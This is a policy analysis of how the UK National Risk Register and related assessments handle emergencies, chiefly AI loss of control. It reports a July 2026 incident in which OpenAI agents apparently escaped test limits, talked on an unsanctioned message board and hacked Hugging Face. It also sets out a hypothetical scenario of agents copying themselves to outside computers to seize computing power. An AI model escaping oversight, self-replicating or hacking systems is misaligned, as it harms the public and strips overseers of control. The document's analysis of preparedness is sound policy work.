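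In March 2026 the National Audit Office, Parliament's independent spending watchdog, published *The UK's resilience to severe space weather*. Solar storms can ground aircraft for weeks, cut power in some areas and disrupt satellite navigation. They have been on the register since 2011, and in 2025 the government put the chance of a severe one within five years at 5–25%. The auditors praised the Met Office's forecasting but found that responsibilities were still unclear after 15 years and that the government had not decided how much disruption it was willing to accept. The centre of government did not fully know how different sectors planned to respond, and had done little to test their plans.

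Hallett blamed the lead department model for part of the problem and recommended abolishing it for whole-system emergencies. The government kept the model, arguing that replacing departments would duplicate their work and confuse the companies they deal with. In April 2025, it wrote the Cabinet Office's joint role into its crisis manual, the Amber Book. Its new guidance for lead departments, promised for the end of 2025, came out almost a year late.

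Exercise Pegasus, which the government scheduled for September to November 2025, was the largest pandemic exercise the UK had ever held. Its three main days involved central and devolved governments, local resilience forums, businesses, charities and academics. Unlike Cygnus, it led quickly to a new national plan, the Pandemic Preparedness Strategy of March 2026, which drew on the exercise's initial findings and covers the period to 2030.

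Hallett recommended publishing exercise reports within three months, and the government said it might need up to 12. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office had still not published the full Pegasus report and was aiming for winter 2026, which would probably miss even the 12-month limit. The delay matters because officials failed to follow up on the lessons of Cygnus, and outsiders cannot check whether they are acting on the lessons of Pegasus without seeing what those are.

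### Too little outside challenge

Officials had been confident in their system. In the House of Lords (2023) debate on *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a committee member recalled Roger Hargreaves telling the committee that governments around the world saw the NSRA as a "gold standard". Until 2021, nobody outside government had reviewed the whole assessment. The committee thought ministers and officials kept too much secret, sometimes for fear of criticism, and that local responders and businesses could not get the information they needed. In reply, the government agreed with the "spirit" of the report, accepted many of its recommendations and promised to consider others.

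Hallett found that groupthink had often undermined the advice given to ministers. She recommended regular use of external red teams and a new independent statutory body to advise on preparedness. In its first response, in January 2025, the UK government said it had already brought more external challenge into risk assessment. It has since added the expert panels and a red team for its assessment of response capabilities. It rejected the statutory body, noting that the National Audit Office and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee already examine its work.

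The UK government's alternative is a series of independent panels, each chaired by someone from outside government, to examine plans for one whole-system risk at a time. It said the panels would interview officials, review documents and make recommendations, and that it would publish the recommendations with its response unless security prevented it. The panels could expose the gaps between assessment and preparation that critics have complained about since 2013. But they would have no legal basis, and the Cabinet Office would commission them to review plans that it shares responsibility for.

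The panels were due to begin work in April 2026, but by July the Cabinet Office had got no further than its pilot.

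## How the register treats artificial intelligence

### The 2023 edition

The 2023 register discussed AI in two short passages, both in the part of the methodology chapter that explains chronic risks. In the first, the government named AI as another risk it was examining and wrote that advances in AI had "a number of implications spanning chronic and acute risks". Its two examples were that AI could increase harmful misinformation and disinformation, and that handling AI improperly could make the economy less competitive. The second passage, a three-paragraph box, was mostly about policy. It mentioned "a range of potential risks" without naming any, and listed the government's plans, including the first global summit on AI safety and a central function to identify and monitor risks from AI.

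AI had no scenario or scores because officials had classed it as a chronic risk and left all chronic risks out of the 2022 NSRA. They reasoned that chronic risks call for changes in policy rather than an emergency response. That makes sense for antimicrobial resistance, which by the same chapter's estimate was killing 7,600 people a year in the UK. It fits AI less well, because the government had just written that AI had acute implications too. However, both of the examples it gave were chronic.

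People could read the 2023 edition as recognising AI or as removing it. Tech Monitor reported that AI had featured in the register for the first time, although critics accused ministers of not knowing how to respond. Yet the government introduced its boxes on climate change, antimicrobial resistance, organised crime and AI as examples of chronic risks "previously found in the NRR", which implies that AI had been in the register and was then removed. If Tech Monitor was right, AI had no earlier entry to remove, but it was still outside the scored assessment from the start because officials had classed it as a chronic risk and removed that category.

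Two government papers on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), published that October just before the summit, discussed catastrophe much more directly. *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, from the Government Office for Science, concluded that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI systems that people failed to control properly, though it noted that many experts thought this very unlikely. *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), discussed loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. It reported that experts disagreed about how likely this was, but that many feared it could be permanent and catastrophic. The House of Lords Library describes one way such a disaster could happen, in which an AI system gains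 control of weapons or financial systems, or people give it that control.

### The Chronic Risks Analysis

The separate process that the government promised in 2023 led to the *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025, which has a four-page entry on AI. Most of the entry is about people misusing AI or its effects on society. Criminals could use it for fraud and to produce child sexual abuse material, and less skilled attackers could use it to break into computer systems. Biased training data could lead to unfair decisions. Automation could put people out of work and shrink the tax base, with repetitive jobs in finance and insurance especially exposed. Looking further ahead, officials thought an AI arms race between countries could make it harder to agree on how to manage misuse.

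A diagram connects AI to seven other risks. Five are chronic, including disinformation and the dominance of large technology companies. The two acute risks are cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The second is connected to AI because someone might use frontier AI to design a biological weapon.

The AI entry has no likelihood or impact score. Officials thought that probability-based assessments worked less well for long-lasting risks that affect whole systems, so they used literature reviews, workshops about possible futures and maps of how risks interact. This method gives readers a good sense of the many ways AI could cause harm, but does not show which ones the government considers most serious.

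The entry does not mention loss of control. Its closest remark is that advances in AI could outpace safety measures. It cites an annex to the Government Office for Science's October 2023 paper, but only to describe what AI systems could do.

The analysis also dates quickly. The government calls it a snapshot and plans a new one before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029. Several of the sources for the AI entry were already two years old when it came out, and its examples of complex tasks were generating content, passing exams and creating images from text. Officials can revise an entry in the register whenever the evidence changes, but AI, the fastest-changing subject, is in the analysis, which they update less often.

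### AI as a cause of other emergencies

The July 2026 register still classes AI as a chronic risk. But at every update of the NSRA and the register, the department responsible for an acute risk must now provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, "manifest in, interact with and exacerbate" it. The government gives cyber attacks as its example. AI can automate their launch, which makes them faster and more efficient and lets less skilled people carry them out.

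This is a sensible way to handle a technology that affects many emergencies at once, and it means AI can now influence the scores. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it has. Cyber attacks on infrastructure were in the same square of the matrix in 2023 and 2026, with a moderate impact and a 5–25% likelihood. The likelihood could have risen almost fivefold without leaving that band. In the 2023 method, the dot was also an average of several attacks, so a large change in one of them might not show. The guide to the 2026 edition does not say how much AI changed any score.

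Events since July suggest that it should be making one. The Straits Times (2026) reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* that Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that there had been more AI-assisted cyber attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. A few days earlier, an attack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. Its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), although officials were still investigating.

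However, the rule only works if there is an acute risk for AI to worsen and a department that owns that risk. If AI systems caused an emergency by themselves, with no human attacker, the rule would not make any department responsible for assessing it.

### Who answers for AI risk

In February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked the Cabinet Office whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that officials keep the register's risks under review so that they remain the best scenarios for emergency planning, and that the Chronic Risks Analysis already covered AI. He also said that a separate AI risk register, held by DSIT, covered the full range of AI risks to the UK, including loss of control. He did not say whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios, nor did he describe the scenarios,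 give their scores or say who was planning for them.

Mohamed also asked DSIT how the government coordinated its preparations for loss of control. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister there, replied by describing research. The AI Security Institute (AISI) was studying whether models were becoming able to evade human control and whether they were inclined to misbehave, and a fund of up to £27 million was supporting work on making AI systems follow human goals. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, named no coordinating body or response plan. In a second answer on the same day, to a question about whether the government's risk modelling was adequate, Narayan (2026) described AISI's role but did not say whether it was.

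Five months later DSIT lost its functions. The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, public sector AI adoption and responsibility for AISI. A new AI Taskforce, with a prime ministerial adviser, is to drive the government's overall strategy. Disinformation and online safety went to the culture department, and science and innovation went to the business department. The government's fact sheet on the changes does not say who took over the AI risk register. In August the chair of the Commons science committee, Dame Chi Onwurah, complained that ministers had still not confirmed where DSIT's teams were going, according to Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026). Narayan is now Minister for AI, attends Cabinet and holds posts in both the Cabinet Office and the business department.

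The Cabinet Office is therefore most likely the department in charge of AI risk, though this is inferred from where the people and powers went. Their move also weakens the reply Jarvis gave in February, when he could refer an MP to another department's register. The Cabinet Office now both decides how to assess national risks and is responsible for the government's main experts on loss of control.

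### Preparations in autumn 2026

On 12 October the government announced that the National Cyber Security Centre and AISI were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out complex tasks with little human supervision. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said that a major AI agent incident could develop faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle, and would require new expertise. Ministers would also look at how to identify and report near misses, and at whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect hospitals and utilities from AI risks, explicitly including loss of control.

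This was the first of these announcements to treat loss of control as something to respond to as well as research. The work is at an early stage, and the government still has to settle the details with Parliament, technical experts and the operators of essential services.

The following month the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in how the UK governs AI. The committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, wanted the government to define the harms and the risks it would accept. It also found, among other gaps, that the UK had no legal powers to gain access to models or stop dangerous activity, and no mandatory incident reporting. These gaps affect risk assessment as well as regulation, because a department that cannot require a company to share its test results or report its near misses will find it difficult to estimate how likely a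 serious incident is.

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), set out their concerns in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Burnham read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of select committee chairs, on 30 November, and Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. In another passage, quoted by The Straits Times, they said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

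Prime Minister Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for an international agreement on four principles: people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check their work, and AI serves the public good. The Prime Minister's Office did not mention the National Risk Register in its announcement. The register is the government's main public list of emergencies, and it has no entry for AI escaping human control, although Burnham considers that risk urgent enough to chair a committee on AI.

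### Putting loss of control through the assessment

The table below applies the NSRA's method to one possible loss-of-control event. The example is the author's own, and the numbers are assumptions chosen to show how the method works.

| Step | Illustrative answer |
|---|---|
| Event | AI agents at a developer get past their limits, copy themselves to outside computers and break into other systems to obtain more computing power |
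| Owner | Cabinet Office |
| Scenario | For two weeks nobody can stop all the copies; data centres fail, disrupting payments and hospital records |
| Horizon | Two years |
| Likelihood | About 3%, which scores 3 |
| Impact | 50 deaths and £5 billion in costs, which scores 4 |

The event meets most of the criteria for a new risk. It has a start and an end, would cause serious harm and would need an emergency response. It is also plausible. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped their test limits, communicated through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a House of Commons letter from Onwurah to Narayan, describes the incident. A national emergency would be far more serious than this incident, but the likelihood threshold of 1 in 100,000 a year is low.

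Officials might still reject the event because it resembles existing entries. The register already covers a failure of digital resilience and disruption to data infrastructure, both with a significant impact and a 5–25% likelihood, and it has several entries for cyber attacks. Hospitals that lose their records need the same backup whatever the cause, but the rest of the response would be different. Engineers restoring a system after a technical fault can assume it will not try to stop them. In this event, they would first have to find and shut down every copy of the agents, some of which might be on computers abroad.

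The choice of owner is less settled than it appears in the table. The Cabinet Office is responsible for AISI and AI strategy, but the business department shares the AI minister and would probably know more about the companies involved. If the Cabinet Office owned the risk, it would assess it using a method that it also sets and coordinates, so outside challenge would matter more than usual.

It is also unclear which time horizon applies. The register assesses accidents over five years and attacks over two, and this event resembles both, because nobody intended it but the agents might work around defences as an attacker would. The government uses the shorter horizon for attacks because attackers change quickly, which is at least as true of AI. Its method of scoring attacks by intent and capability also suits AI, because AISI researches roughly equivalent questions about whether models are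 inclined to misbehave and whether they can evade control.

The time horizon greatly affects the likelihood score of a growing risk. Suppose the chance of an event is 1% in the first year and doubles each year. The chance that it happens at least once over two years is 1 − (0.99 × 0.98), or about 3%, which scores 3. Over five years it is 1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.84), or about 28%, which scores 5, the highest score. The same risk could therefore score 3 if officials classify it as an attack and 5 if they classify it as an accident.

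Any estimate of the yearly chance would be very uncertain. If one group of experts put the two-year chance at 0.1% and another at 10%, their likelihood scores would be 1 and 4. Uncertainty lines covering that range would cross most of the chart and be little help to someone setting priorities.

The register's method excludes highly unlikely extremes, and many experts would put a permanent, global loss of control over AI in that category. If officials left it out, they could give planners a manageable two-week emergency to work with, but they would not have assessed the outcome that worries people most. If they kept it in, it would get the same impact score of 5 as far smaller disasters, and planners would have to prepare for an emergency from which recovery might be impossible. Although the method can handle a serious incident involving AI agents, it has no good way to handle a catastrophe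 that people could prevent but could not respond to afterwards.

### The case for a separate entry and the case against

Mohamed raised the question of an entry in Parliament, but the strongest arguments for one come from the government's own security bodies. A peer quoted two of them in a House of Lords debate published by Westminster Brief. The director-general of MI5 had warned of future risks from autonomous AI systems that evade human oversight, and AISI had warned that the worst case was a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". The Cabinet Office has since said that an incident involving AI agents could outpace existing emergency arrangements. If so, planning for shared consequences such as power cuts will not be enough. A separate entry would require a department to set out what the incident might look like and what capabilities the country would need. It would also let hospitals,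 companies and local planners see that scenario, since they cannot plan from an AI risk register that ministers describe only in general terms.

Supporters could also point to "disease X", which has an entry and scores even though nobody knows what the pathogen will be. The comparison is imperfect, because past pandemics give assessors some basis for estimating how often one occurs, whereas loss of control of AI has never caused a national emergency. But the government's record on infectious disease shows the danger of waiting for a precedent. Before Covid-19, officials planned for a large influenza pandemic but assumed that any other new infection would stay small, as SARS had.

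Jarvis came closest to making an official case against an entry, although he did not reject one outright. The register exists to help people prepare for emergencies, so a scenario belongs there only if it helps them do that, and other documents can cover the wider dangers of AI. The evidence supports his case. The House of Lords Library notes high uncertainty about the likelihood, nature and timing of loss-of-control incidents, and *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), reports continuing disagreement about what the risks from AI are and how likely they are. A precise-looking score could therefore give false confidence. An entry might also encourage ministers to think that planning a response had dealt with the problem, when the most important work is to prevent AI systems from escaping control.

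The objection about uncertainty applies most strongly to an entry for permanent loss of control, which would be close to guesswork, and much less to one for a serious but recoverable incident involving AI agents. Officials are already working on how to respond to such an incident, and they will need a scenario for that work whether or not they publish it.
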